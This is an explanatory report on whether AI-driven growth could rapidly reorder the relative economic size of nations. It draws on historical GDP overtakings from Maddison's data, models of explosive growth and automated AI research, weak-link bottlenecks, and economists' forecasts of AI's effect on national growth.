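# Could AI-driven growth quickly reorder the relative economic size of nations?

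## How quickly have economies overtaken one another before?

The relative economic size of countries normally changes over generations, but some economists and AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause such a change within a few years. Their argument is based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. A country that built AGI first, or put it to use fastest, might outgrow its rivals by enough to change the ranking of the world's economies within a decade. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, asks whether AI will bring a second "Great Divergence", the name historians use for the gap in living standards that opened between Europe and Asia around the time of the Industrial Revolution.

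People in this debate tend to conflate three claims: that AI may raise growth, that it may raise growth more in some countries than in others, and that the difference may be large enough, for long enough, to change how countries rank by economic size. Evidence for one claim gives little support to the next. Suppose one economy is half the size of another and the two would otherwise grow at the same rate. If AI added one percentage point a year to the smaller country's growth and half a point to the larger one's, both would end up far richer, but the smaller would still need well over a century to catch up.

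### Measuring the size of an economy

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything produced inside a country in a year, whoever owns the producers. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025) defines it as a sum of value added, so a carmaker contributes the price of the car minus the price of the steel and parts that went into it, and nothing is counted twice. Gross national income (GNI) is the income earned by a country's residents, including profits from assets they own abroad. If an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia, the output counts towards Malaysian GDP and the profit towards American GNI. GDP and GNI are close for most large countries today, but the gap could widen if a few countries owned most of the world's AI.

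Comparing countries also requires a common currency. One method converts each GDP at market exchange rates. Another, purchasing power parity (PPP), converts it by what the money buys at home, so that a haircut in Chengdu counts for about as much as the same haircut in Chicago. Broadberry's *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, a survey of historical GDP research, explains that historians prefer PPP because exchange rates may move to clear international asset markets and so can differ from the prices people pay. However, PPP results depend on the basket of goods used. Comparing Britain and Italy using British spending patterns gives a different answer from using Italian ones, so statisticians settle on a compromise set of weights.

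Whether China has overtaken the United States depends on whether GDP is measured at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP). At market rates, the IMF's April 2026 figures put the United States at $32.38 trillion and China at $20.85 trillion, as reported by Upstox (2026). At PPP, the IMF has ranked China first since the mid-2010s. Market rates are the better guide to what a country can buy from abroad, and PPP to the volume of goods and services it produces.

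One more term explains where growth comes from. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In the standard accounting,

growth of GDP ≈ growth of TFP + *a* × growth of capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour,

where *a* is the share of national income that goes to capital, commonly about a third. A country can therefore outgrow another by adding people or machines, or by using them better. Rich countries already have a great deal of capital, and the Council of Economic Advisers notes that their growth comes mainly from TFP.

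### The arithmetic of overtaking

Suppose a leader's GDP is *L*, a rival's is *R*, and the rival grows faster by a constant gap *g*, the difference between the two annual growth rates. With continuous compounding the ratio *L*/*R* shrinks by the factor e^(−*gt*) over *t* years. The two economies are equal when that ratio reaches one, which happens after

*t* = ln(*L*/*R*) / *g* years.

For a rival half the leader's size, ln 2 is 0.693. A growth gap of 3 percentage points then gives 23 years to parity. Ten points gives 7 years, and 25 points gives under 3. (Published growth rates compound once a year, which stretches the answer a little: a rival growing at 27% against a leader's 2% needs 3.2 years instead of 2.8.)

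For a given relative starting size, only the gap between growth rates affects how long a rival takes to overtake the leader. A rival growing at 5% against 2% takes just as long as one growing at 30% against 27%, so an AI boom that lifted every country equally would leave the ranking where it was. Multiplying the gap by the years it lasts gives the rival's accumulated extra growth. A rival half the leader's size needs about 69 percentage points to catch up, however they are spread over time, and one a tenth of the leader's size needs 230. A large gap that ends too early falls short of the total, as happened in at least one spectacular historical case.

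### The record

The main source is the economist Angus Maddison, who spent decades assembling GDP estimates at PPP for the whole world. The Maddison Project (2023) continues his work and covers 169 countries up to 2022. The table below uses the levels and growth rates from *HS–8* in Maddison (2003), which stop at 2001. The dates of parity assume steady growth within each period.

| Countries | Period | Growth gap (points a year) | Result |
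|---|---|---|---|
| Britain over France | 1700–1820 | 0.5 | Level shortly before 1820 |
| United States over Britain | 1820–1870 | 2.2 | Level about 1870 |
| United States over China | 1870–1913 | 3.4 | Level about 1890 |
| Japan over Britain | 1950–1973 | 6.4 | Level about 1963 |
| Japan over the United States | 1950–1973 | 5.4 | From 11% to 35% of US GDP, never level |
| China over Japan | 1973–2001 | 4.0 | From 60% to 174% of Japan's GDP |

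The estimates in the early rows are rough. Maddison himself warned that estimates for years before 1820 rely more on conjecture, and Broadberry describes much of the pre-1870 data as "guesstimation". The British and French economies are within about 2% of each other in 1820, a gap well within any plausible margin of error.

Britain's rise is the obvious precedent for a technology that reorders the world economy, and it was slow. Britain's share of world GDP went from 2.9% in 1700 to 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870. Between 1820 and 1870, when the gap in growth rates was widest, its economy grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the world's. Newer estimates in Broadberry's survey show British GDP growing by 0.49% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 1.21% in the second half and 2.08% in the first half of the nineteenth. He concludes that the Industrial Revolution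 had less to do with growing faster than with avoiding the years of shrinkage that had previously cancelled out growth. On Maddison's figures, Britain never had the world's largest economy, despite being the first country to industrialize. China's economy was nearly twice the size of Britain's in 1870 and still slightly larger in 1913.

People writing about AI rely on the British case. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that a similar rise would take the United States from about a quarter of world output to about 70%. In Maddison's tables, Britain's share took from 1500 to 1870 to rise eightfold, and it rose only about threefold in the last 170 years of that period.

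The Great Divergence was a larger change than Britain's own rise because it altered the relative economic size of whole continents. In 1820 Asia without Japan produced 56% of world GDP, while Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced 25%. By 1950 the Asian share was 15% and the Western share 57%. That reversal took 130 years, so it required a gap in annual growth of only about 1.6 percentage points. Incomes per person also diverged. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, estimate that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950. Scholars have argued for decades about when the divergence began. Broadberry dates it to around 1700, based on a comparison of Europe's leading economies with China's richest region, the Yangzi delta, rather than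 with China as a whole. By the 1820s income per person in the delta was about half the Dutch level.

The US economy drew level with Britain's in total size around 1870, after half a century of growing about two percentage points a year faster. Almost all of that gap came from population growth. The American population grew by 2.83% a year between 1820 and 1870 and the British by 0.79%, while output per person rose at nearly the same pace in both countries (1.34% and 1.26%). Broadberry and Fukao, in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, find that GDP per person was still higher in Britain in 1870, but that the United States had overtaken it by 1913.

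Japan's history shows the risk of extrapolating a growth rate. Between 1950 and 1973 its economy grew by 9.29% a year, against 3.93% in the United States. It began that period at less than half the size of Britain's economy and passed it in about thirteen years. Had that difference in growth rates with the United States continued, Japan would have drawn level around 1994. Forecasters once expected Japan to become the world's largest economy, according to Arab News' *Germany overtakes Japan as third-biggest economy* (2024). But from 1973 to 2001 Japan grew slightly more slowly than the United States. In the terms used above, Japan needed about 220 points of extra growth to catch up and had accumulated about 116 by 1973. Project Syndicate's *Japan As Number Three* puts Japanese growth at 4.5% a year in the 1980s and barely 1% since the early 1990s.

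China passed Japan partly because of Japan's slowdown and partly because of its own growth, which officially averaged roughly 10% a year from 1990 to 2010 (Maddison's estimates are lower). The resulting gap of around 9 percentage points, sustained for two decades, is the widest on record between economies of this size. The date of the overtaking again depends on the measure. At PPP, China was already far larger than Japan by 2001. At market rates, it ranked tenth in the world in 1978 and reached 88% of Japan's GDP in 2008, according to *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese government research institute RIETI. It moved ahead in 2010, with $5.88 trillion against $5.47 trillion, according to Lah's *Move over Japan* (CNN, 2011). At the time, Japan's government expected China to pass the United States within twenty years. China's growth has since slowed considerably, and the IMF forecasts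 4.5% for 2026, against 2.3% for the United States.

The European Union's relative decline has been gradual, with no single dramatic overtaking. Its share of world GDP fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to IMF PPP data cited by the Council of Economic Advisers. A share halves in 45 years if growth is about 1.5 percentage points a year below the world average, a gap that would attract little notice in any one year. The Council attributes the decline to fast growth in emerging markets and to slow growth in Germany and many other EU members compared with other rich countries. PPP gives poorer countries more weight than market exchange rates do, so emerging economies' growth counts for more in these figures.

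### Currency moves and collapse

Some changes of rank have little to do with growth. Germany passed Japan in dollar terms in 2023, even though Japan's economy grew by 1.9% that year and Germany's shrank by 0.3%. The yen had lost almost a fifth of its value against the dollar over two years, which economists cited in The Financial Express' *Germany overtakes Japan as third-biggest economy* (2024) gave as the main reason. Katz (2024), in *Germany Surpasses Japan At #3 Nominal GDP Spot; Does It Mean Anything?*, attributes most of the reversal to a 40% fall of the yen against the euro since 2012. Between 2012 and 2014 alone, Japan's GDP in dollars fell from $6.2 trillion to $4.9 trillion without anything like a depression in Japan.

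India, by contrast, has grown fast while falling in the rankings. The IMF had expected it to pass Japan in 2025, but it did not. By April 2026 it had slipped two places to sixth while remaining the fastest-growing major economy, and in August a minister confirmed the ranking to parliament, with GDP at $3.92 trillion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Indian Economy Slips To Sixth Position With $3.92 Tn GDP* (2026). In October the IMF forecast 2026 growth of 7.0% for India and 0.7% for Japan, and moved India up to fourth for 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *India expected to overtake Japan as world's 4th largest economy in 2027* (2026). That move means little, because the figures in iFeng's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026) put India at $4.52 trillion, Britain at $4.49 trillion and Japan at $4.47 trillion. About 1% separates fourth place from sixth, so an ordinary month's exchange-rate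 movements could reorder all three.

Economic collapse changes rankings faster than growth does, and unlike a currency move, it reflects a real change in output. In 1973 the Soviet Union had the world's second-largest economy at PPP, with 9.4% of world GDP. By 2001 the same territory produced 3.6% and ranked sixth. Its output shrank by an average of 0.42% a year while the world's grew by 3.05%, a gap of about 3.5 percentage points a year, although most of the decline came in the few years around the Soviet break-up. Several countries moved up the ranking as a result without growing any faster.

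### What a reordering within ten years would need

Dividing the total growth advantage a rival needs by ten gives the annual advantage needed to catch up in a decade. A rival at 90% of the leader's size must grow only 1.1 points a year faster than the leader, which is an ordinary difference. A rival at two-thirds of the leader's size needs 4.1 points, one at half needs 6.9 and one at a quarter needs 13.9.

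China's economy grew about 9 percentage points a year faster than Japan's for some twenty years, enough to overtake an economy twice its size in eight years. Postwar Japan outgrew Britain by about 6.4 points a year for twenty-three years. China and Japan were both poor when they started. Japan's output per person was a fifth of the American level in 1950, and China's was a twentieth in 1973, so both could grow by adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. No large economy has sustained a gap of 14 percentage points, let alone 25, for a decade.

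Countries already at the technological frontier have managed much less. The United States had the best long run, growing about 2 percentage points a year faster than Britain from 1820 to 1913, and more than half of that gap came from faster population growth. At that rate, an economy half the size of its rival needs 35 years to catch up. For AI to reorder the largest economies within a decade by speeding up a rich country's growth, that country would have to outgrow its rivals by a margin that, so far, only poor countries catching up have sustained for that long.

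## How could AI make economic growth explode, and what could prevent it?

Once machines can do people's work, standard growth models easily produce growth several times faster than any rich country has achieved. In this literature, explosive growth means growth of world output above 30% a year, which doubles output in 2.6 years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, used that threshold because it is ten times the average rate since 1900. The models treat the world, or a single country, as one economy, so they help answer whether AI raises growth but not which countries gain most.

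### Why more machines do not speed up growth today

The usual starting point is the equation

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*a* × *N*^(1−*a*),

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *N* is the number of workers, *A* is technology (TFP) and *a* is capital's share of income, about a third. Doubling capital and workers together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because each machine then has fewer people to work with it. Davidson gives the example of laptops. The first billion new ones would make many people more productive, but after ten billion the next billion would hardly matter. A country can invest in machines but it cannot invest in adults, so in the long run income per person grows about as fast as technology does.

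Davidson argues that for most of history, population grew as technology improved. Better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up over thousands of years. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as incomes rose. New ideas have since made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth in the most advanced economies has been roughly constant. AI systems that could do research would restore the loop, because better technology would pay for more AI systems.

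Many economists instead model the same history as one in which a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution, such as a move to production that needs less land, raised growth once. This explanation gives much less reason to expect AI to raise growth again, but the data from before 1700 are too poor to show which explanation is right.

### When investment can buy labour

Suppose machines can do every task. Workers then drop out of the equation as a separate input, and output becomes proportional to capital: *Y* = *B* × *K*, where *B* is the output that a dollar of capital yields in a year. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output and a fraction *δ* of its capital wears out each year,

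growth rate = *s* × *B* − *δ*.

Under full automation, capital no longer has diminishing returns, and growth depends on how quickly machines produce enough to pay for more machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the economy invests 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that each dollar of annual output needs $2.50 of capital, so *B*, the annual output per dollar of capital, is 0.4. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is no faster than today. For 30% growth at the same investment rate, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 of output a year. Full automation therefore brings explosive growth only if the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce. In Korinek and Suh's 2024 model, growth in a fully automated economy settles near 18% a year, which is far above any rate recorded for a rich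 country but below the threshold for explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap an AI worker would have to be. They took a rough figure for the computation a human brain performs, 10^15 operations a second, and divided it by what a dollar of AI hardware delivered in 2023. The result was about $15,000 of hardware and electricity for the equivalent of one worker. They then let the economy divide its investment between AI workers and ordinary capital, with no technological progress at all. Their condition for 30% growth implies that

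growth rate ≈ 0.3 × *s* × (150,000 / *c*)^0.7,

where *c* is the cost of an AI worker in dollars. The table applies this formula to an economy that invests a fifth of its output, and ignores wear. Because AI workers, other capital and output all grow at the same rate, the last column is also the time it takes the machines to double in number.

| Cost of one AI worker | What the figure stands for | Growth a year | Doubling time |
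|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Computing ten times cheaper than in 2023 | 151% | 5.5 months |
| $15,000 | Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate | 30% | 2.3 years |
| $115,000 | The same, plus a $100,000 industrial robot | 7% | 9.6 years |
| $150,000 | A brain ten times harder to match | 6% | 11.6 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of their main calculation, though they mention that a spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, growth would fall from 30% to 7%. Many would not need one, and robots would presumably get cheaper as factories made more of them, so growth in a fully automated economy would probably fall between those two rates. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that if 30% of the machines wore out each year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output instead of 20%, as some East Asian economies have done, to keep growing explosively. Falling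 hardware prices would make such growth easier. They cite a halving every two and a half years, which would make computing ten times cheaper in a little over eight years.

In Hanson's 2001 model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, robots and computers are at first too expensive for all but the jobs that suit them best, but later do most jobs. Annual growth then rises from 4.3% to roughly the rate at which computing improves, which Hanson put at 40%.

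Doubling the number of workers, human or artificial, does not obviously make each person twice as well off. If the new AI workers mainly built more AI workers, GDP would rise because it counts investment, but households might notice little change. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth in consumption per person would be much harder without faster technological progress. They add that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest would need no new technology if resources were plentiful.

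### When machines also do the research

So far the growth rate jumps and then stays put. It keeps rising if machines also improve the technology. Erdil and Besiroglu write the model as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β, with the growth rate of *A* proportional to *I*^λ / *A*^φ,

where *I* is spending on research. The exponent β measures the returns to capital once capital includes AI workers, λ measures how much extra research spending helps, and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is superexponential, meaning that its rate itself rises over time, if

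β + λ/φ > 1.

An economy that is 1% larger can spend 1% more on research, which eventually makes its technology λ/φ% better, and its additional capital directly adds another β% to output. When the two add up to more than 1%, each round of growth leads to a larger one. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32 from a well-known study of American research productivity, so β only has to exceed 0.68. If doubling every factory, worker and machine would double output, β is 1, well above that threshold. Growth theorists take explosive growth seriously mainly because standard parameter values satisfy this condition even with ideas getting harder to find.

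With β and λ both set to 1, the equations imply that the growth rate rises roughly with the fourth root of output, so output must grow sixteenfold before the rate doubles. The run below starts at 10% a year, about China's growth rate during its boom.

| Years from start | Output at a steady 10% | Output with automated research | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 13% |
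| 20 | 7.4 | 16 | 20% |
| 26.7 | 14 | 81 | 30% |
| 30 | 20 | 256 | 40% |

The equations give infinite output after 40 years because they leave out whatever would stop the process in reality. The two paths hardly differ for the first decade. If growth starts at 3% instead of 10%, it takes 120 years to reach 30%. Over the ten or twenty years relevant to a quick reordering of economies, the cost of the machines matters more than the feedback from general research, unless research in some important field responds much faster than the historical average.

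### Research on AI itself

AI software may be such a field. Better AI systems can improve the software that runs them, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers, and more capable ones, which then improve the software again. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect this loop to run faster than one that relies on improving hardware, because a company can use an improved system almost immediately, while new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

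A loop of this kind does not have to accelerate. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, the outcome depends on how many times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Exactly one doubling gives steady exponential growth, and more than one gives acceleration. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. They calculate that if returns stayed that high after AI research was fully automated, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

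AI researchers test new ideas by running experiments on large amounts of computing power. If those experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Training time could also limit growth, since training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation had to take three months and improved on the last by a fixed proportion, progress would be very fast but would not keep accelerating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models another limit, the research tasks that only humans can do. In its model, the growth of research capacity eventually depends on the slower of two rates: how fast effective computing power grows, and how fast human-only tasks become less of a limit on research as their share shrinks. The less easily other tasks can replace the human ones, the faster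 that share has to shrink.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close the loop of AI improving AI research is to sustaining itself. It measures AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The paper finds that progress would accelerate without extra people or computing power if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Its rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. That figure depends on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work with AI, which are weak evidence, but it has been rising. The paper also distinguishes narrow from broad capabilities. A system could become extremely good at making AI algorithms more efficient without getting much better at running a hospital or a building site, in which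 case AI progress would speed up sharply without a matching rise in GDP.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects AI research to the rest of the economy. Its model has several research sectors, where discoveries in one help research in the others, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation the paper describes as simple, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite output within six years. This result is far more dramatic than the run above because software improves much more readily in response to research than the economy's technology as a whole does. The simulation's speed depends on trends in AI progress carrying over to the point of full automation.

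### Weak links

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to one idea, which economists call bottlenecks, weak links or Baumol effects. An economy depends on many tasks, and when some become very cheap, those that remain slow and expensive limit total output. Aghion, Jones and Jones include this effect in their model of AI as automation. They find that growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research, but can stay limited even if automation is nearly complete.

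Economists measure the strength of weak links by the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. If it is below one, every task is essential. Take an economy with two equally important groups of tasks, *X* and *Z*, and an elasticity of one half. Output is then

*Y* = 1 / (½/*X* + ½/*Z*).

With one unit of each, output is 1. If AI supplied unlimited *X* for free, the first term would vanish and output would rise to 2. Unlimited amounts of half of what the economy does would therefore only double output. If the doubling took ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points a year to growth over that decade and nothing afterward.

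The example assumes that the people who used to do *X* produce nothing afterwards. If they all move into *Z* and are equally good at it, *Z* doubles and output reaches 4. Much of the published disagreement comes from this choice and from the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti hold the remaining inputs fixed, which gives the general formula

gain in output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where *s* is now the share of GDP that goes to the tasks AI makes free and σ is the elasticity. Free software, with 2% of GDP, would make the United States about 2% richer at σ = 0.5. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, they use σ = 0.3 and get a gain of about 18%. Letting the displaced workers and machines move to other tasks would raise that to nearly 80%.

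Erdil and Besiroglu do let inputs move between tasks. They find that if machines did 90% of tasks at negligible cost, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half, output would rise a hundredfold. Spread over 17 years, that one-off gain would average 30% a year, even with people still doing a tenth of all tasks. They take their elasticities from studies of capital and labour, which give values between 0.45 and 0.87. However, Jones and Tonetti point out that the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks when firms can switch tasks from people to machines. Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks well for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

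### How slowly could weak links give way?

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation and research speed each other up over time. They measured how American industries automated after 1950 and found that 87% of productivity growth in private business would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks after that year. If AI continues the same pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) presents a newer version of the fast case, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040.

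The slow scenario offers limited reassurance because its long-run growth rate is still 19% a year, although the economy approaches that rate so gradually that the difference is barely noticeable for decades. The measurements behind the scenario are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, and they call the measurement heroic.

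Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones and Tonetti, accepts their framework but disputes the timing. The weak links in their model are human labour, so they stop mattering once general-purpose robots can do whatever people still do. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around the end of the decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's model behaves similarly once the last human task is automated. They disagree mainly about when robots will be able to do work like rewiring an old building, and the blog's case for 2030 largely extrapolates from rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks.

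Erdil and Besiroglu add that most of the gains from automation should come late. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automating the last ones raises output far more than automating the first, so automating 1% of tasks every year would add little to growth for a long time and a great deal near the end.

### What the national accounts can reveal

If machines were about to replace labour throughout the economy, early signs should appear in ordinary economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for such signs, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital, and found most of the signs missing.

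More recent figures are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's data for American private business, capital's share of income was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. Full automation would take it to 100%. Although computers have become enormously more powerful since 1985, Charles Jones shows that information technology's share of American output has stayed between about 3% and 4.5%, because computers fell in price as fast as their use spread. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that desktop computers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at around 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

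These tests are good at showing that an explosion has not started but much worse at predicting whether one will, because annual statistics give little warning of a process whose largest gains come at the end. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the paths with and without full automation are indistinguishable for 75 years. In their central case, growth accelerates while capital's share stays about the same.

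### Energy, land and the speed of building

Even with advanced AI, land is limited and factories need power and materials. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that built-up areas cover around 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If energy and land use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would fill the habitable land in 16 years and use all the sunlight in about 27. These limits would therefore stop explosive growth only after it had been under way for years.

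The speed of construction could prevent explosive growth. At 30% growth, factories, power stations and mines have to double about every two and a half years if output needs them in today's proportions. China's economy took about seven years to double at its sustained rate of 10%, and its best single years were around 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling China's best rate is not far-fetched if AI helps with the building. That is possible, but China was catching up with richer economies, while an automated economy would need to build robots, chip factories and power plants on a scale nobody has attempted. Erdil and Besiroglu still think such limits are unlikely to block explosive growth. Their cruder calculation, based on how often new obstacles have appeared as growth sped up in the past, gives a 40% chance that one would appear before growth rose tenfold.

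The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thought 30% growth very unlikely, partly for this reason. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* he says that 25 years at that rate would make people roughly a thousand times richer (the exact figure is nearer 700). That would require replacing whole systems several times within a working life, as airports and airlines replaced stables and coaches. Automation would not be enough, because many services do not improve with more machines. Ten times as many self-driving cars would make a city's traffic worse, for example. Someone would have to invent a much faster way to travel, and invention often needs physical experiments that take years, however quickly the AI thinks.

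Davidson replied that large gains need not involve new infrastructure. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some people spend over $1 million, so raising everyone to their standard would be a hundredfold increase, equivalent to 18 years of 30% growth. He also expected AI to provide unlimited expert advice in medicine, law and engineering. Benjamin Jones answered that poor countries already have access to better technology than they use, and that they are held back by corruption, conflict and weak property rights, which AI would not obviously fix. He also doubted that abundant advice would add much to GDP, since its price would collapse. He calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by 50%, whereas Davidson calculated a fourfold increase. The formula above gives Davidson's result with the elasticity he used, two-thirds, and Jones's with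 an elasticity of about 0.37. Their views moved closer during the exchange, and Jones allowed that a limited burst of 30% growth, for a decade or so, was more plausible than a sustained one.

### Rules and resistance

Doctors, lawyers and public employees could try to keep AI out of their work, and Benjamin Jones expects they would meaningfully slow its adoption. Governments may also restrict AI for safety reasons, or because companies cannot yet rely on it to do what they intend. In the models, a law that requires a human to check the work has the same effect as a task that machines cannot do. If people kept doing a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were one-third, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives an eightfold rise in output. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 23% a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive.

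Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would hold for decades against such large profits and military advantages. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite international agreements, and note that Britain's bans on exporting machinery and skilled workers did little to stop industrialization abroad. The British example only partly supports their view, because those bans were meant to keep technology from foreigners, and domestic rules on hospitals or building sites are easier to enforce. Davidson argues more persuasively that if even one region allowed full automation and grew explosively, others would probably follow, or that region would come to account for most of world output. Resistance may therefore delay explosive growth in most places without preventing it everywhere.

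### What growth above 30% would take

The models agree with one another more than their conclusions suggest. Davidson gave explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10%, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even, using similar equations but different judgements about whether the real world would meet the conditions. For growth to pass 30% a year, all of the following would have to hold:

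- Machines can do nearly all tasks, including physical ones, or at least so many of them that the one-off gain is very large.
- They are cheap. At today's investment rates a dollar of capital has to yield about $1.75 of output a year, compared with roughly 40 cents now, or the economy has to save far more.
- Builders can roughly double the stock of factories, robots and power plants every two and a half years, about twice as fast as China's best years, or get much more output from each one.
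- Laws, owners and workers allow machines to take over the tasks that would otherwise become bottlenecks.
- The change happens quickly. A hundredfold rise in output averages 30% a year if it takes 17 years, and only 6% if it takes 80.

An economy with cheap enough AI workers could grow explosively without automated research, so automated research is not on the list. But it could make these workers cheap and capable much sooner, and then keep the growth rate rising until land, energy or a task that nobody has automated limits it.

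## How far apart do economists expect AI to push national growth rates?

Most economists who forecast the next ten or twenty years expect far less than explosive growth. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates of how much AI will raise the level of GDP, ranging from about 1% to more than 45%. An economy that is 7% larger after ten years than it would have been without AI has grown only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster.

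At the top of the range, 45% is a gain in the size of the economy in one estimate and an annual growth rate in another. Aldasoro and coauthors, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), estimate that after ten years AI could make the American economy 20% to 45% larger than it would otherwise have been. In Hanson's model of full automation, the world economy grows by 45% a year, which would make it 41 times as large after a decade. The Council mentions Hanson's result but otherwise leaves AGI out of its analysis, so its other estimates are all for AI that replaces people in only some tasks.

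A 2010 study cited by the Council put the gain from the whole information technology revolution at about 14% of American GDP. Goldman Sachs's estimate for AI is half that, at 7% after ten years. AI investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, which the Council argues seems to rule out the lowest estimates. This does not follow, because the 1.3% measures spending on AI rather than the productivity gains that those estimates cover. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever makes good use of it.

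### Why the estimates differ

Two groups of economists can use the same method and get answers ten times apart. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, compare two estimates for the United States that both rest on one multiplication:

productivity gain = share of work AI can do × share of that work worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of all costs.

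Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI can do 20% of work, that automating 23% of that is profitable, and that doing so saves 27% of the labour cost. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 60%, 50% and 40% for the same three figures. Labour makes up about 57% of costs in both calculations, judging by the published results. Acemoglu's figures therefore give a productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's give 6.8%.

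Much of the evidence for the savings comes from experiments published in 2023, in which programmers, office workers and customer support agents used the AI tools of the time. Current systems can do much more, so Acemoglu's 20% now looks too low as an estimate of what AI can do. His 23% is harder to dismiss, because it depends on what companies find worth paying for.

### How much a gain changes relative size

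If AI raises a leader's GDP by a fraction *x* and a rival's by a fraction *y*, the ratio of the leader's GDP to the rival's is multiplied by (1 + *x*) / (1 + *y*). If the leader gains 45% over ten years and the rival gains half as much, 22.5%, the ratio rises by about 18% (1.45 / 1.225 ≈ 1.18). The table repeats the calculation for other estimates from the Council's range.

| Estimate of the leader's gain after ten years | Added growth a year | Change in the size ratio if the rival gains half as much |
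|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Penn Wharton Budget Model) | 0.15 points | 0.7% |
| 7% (Goldman Sachs) | 0.7 points | 3.4% |
| 15% (PricewaterhouseCoopers, upper end) | 1.4 points | 7.0% |
| 45% (Aldasoro and coauthors, upper end) | 3.8 points | 18.4% |

If the leader gained 45% over the decade and a rival half its size gained 22.5%, the rival would end at 42% of the leader's size. AI can change the ranking only if the smaller economy gains more. If the gains were reversed, the smaller economy would overtake the larger one only if it had started at least about 85% as large.

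### Why rich countries may gain more

Assuming that one country gains half as much as another is close to what Cerutti and colleagues find for low-income countries compared with the United States. They describe each country by its exposure, preparedness and access. Exposure is the share of workers whose occupations overlap heavily with what AI can do, which is about 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Preparedness is an IMF index, from zero to one, of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is the availability of chips, data centres and models, and the main scenarios assume that every country has it in full. The productivity gain in a country is then

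benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure in the country) / (preparedness × exposure in the benchmark country) × access.

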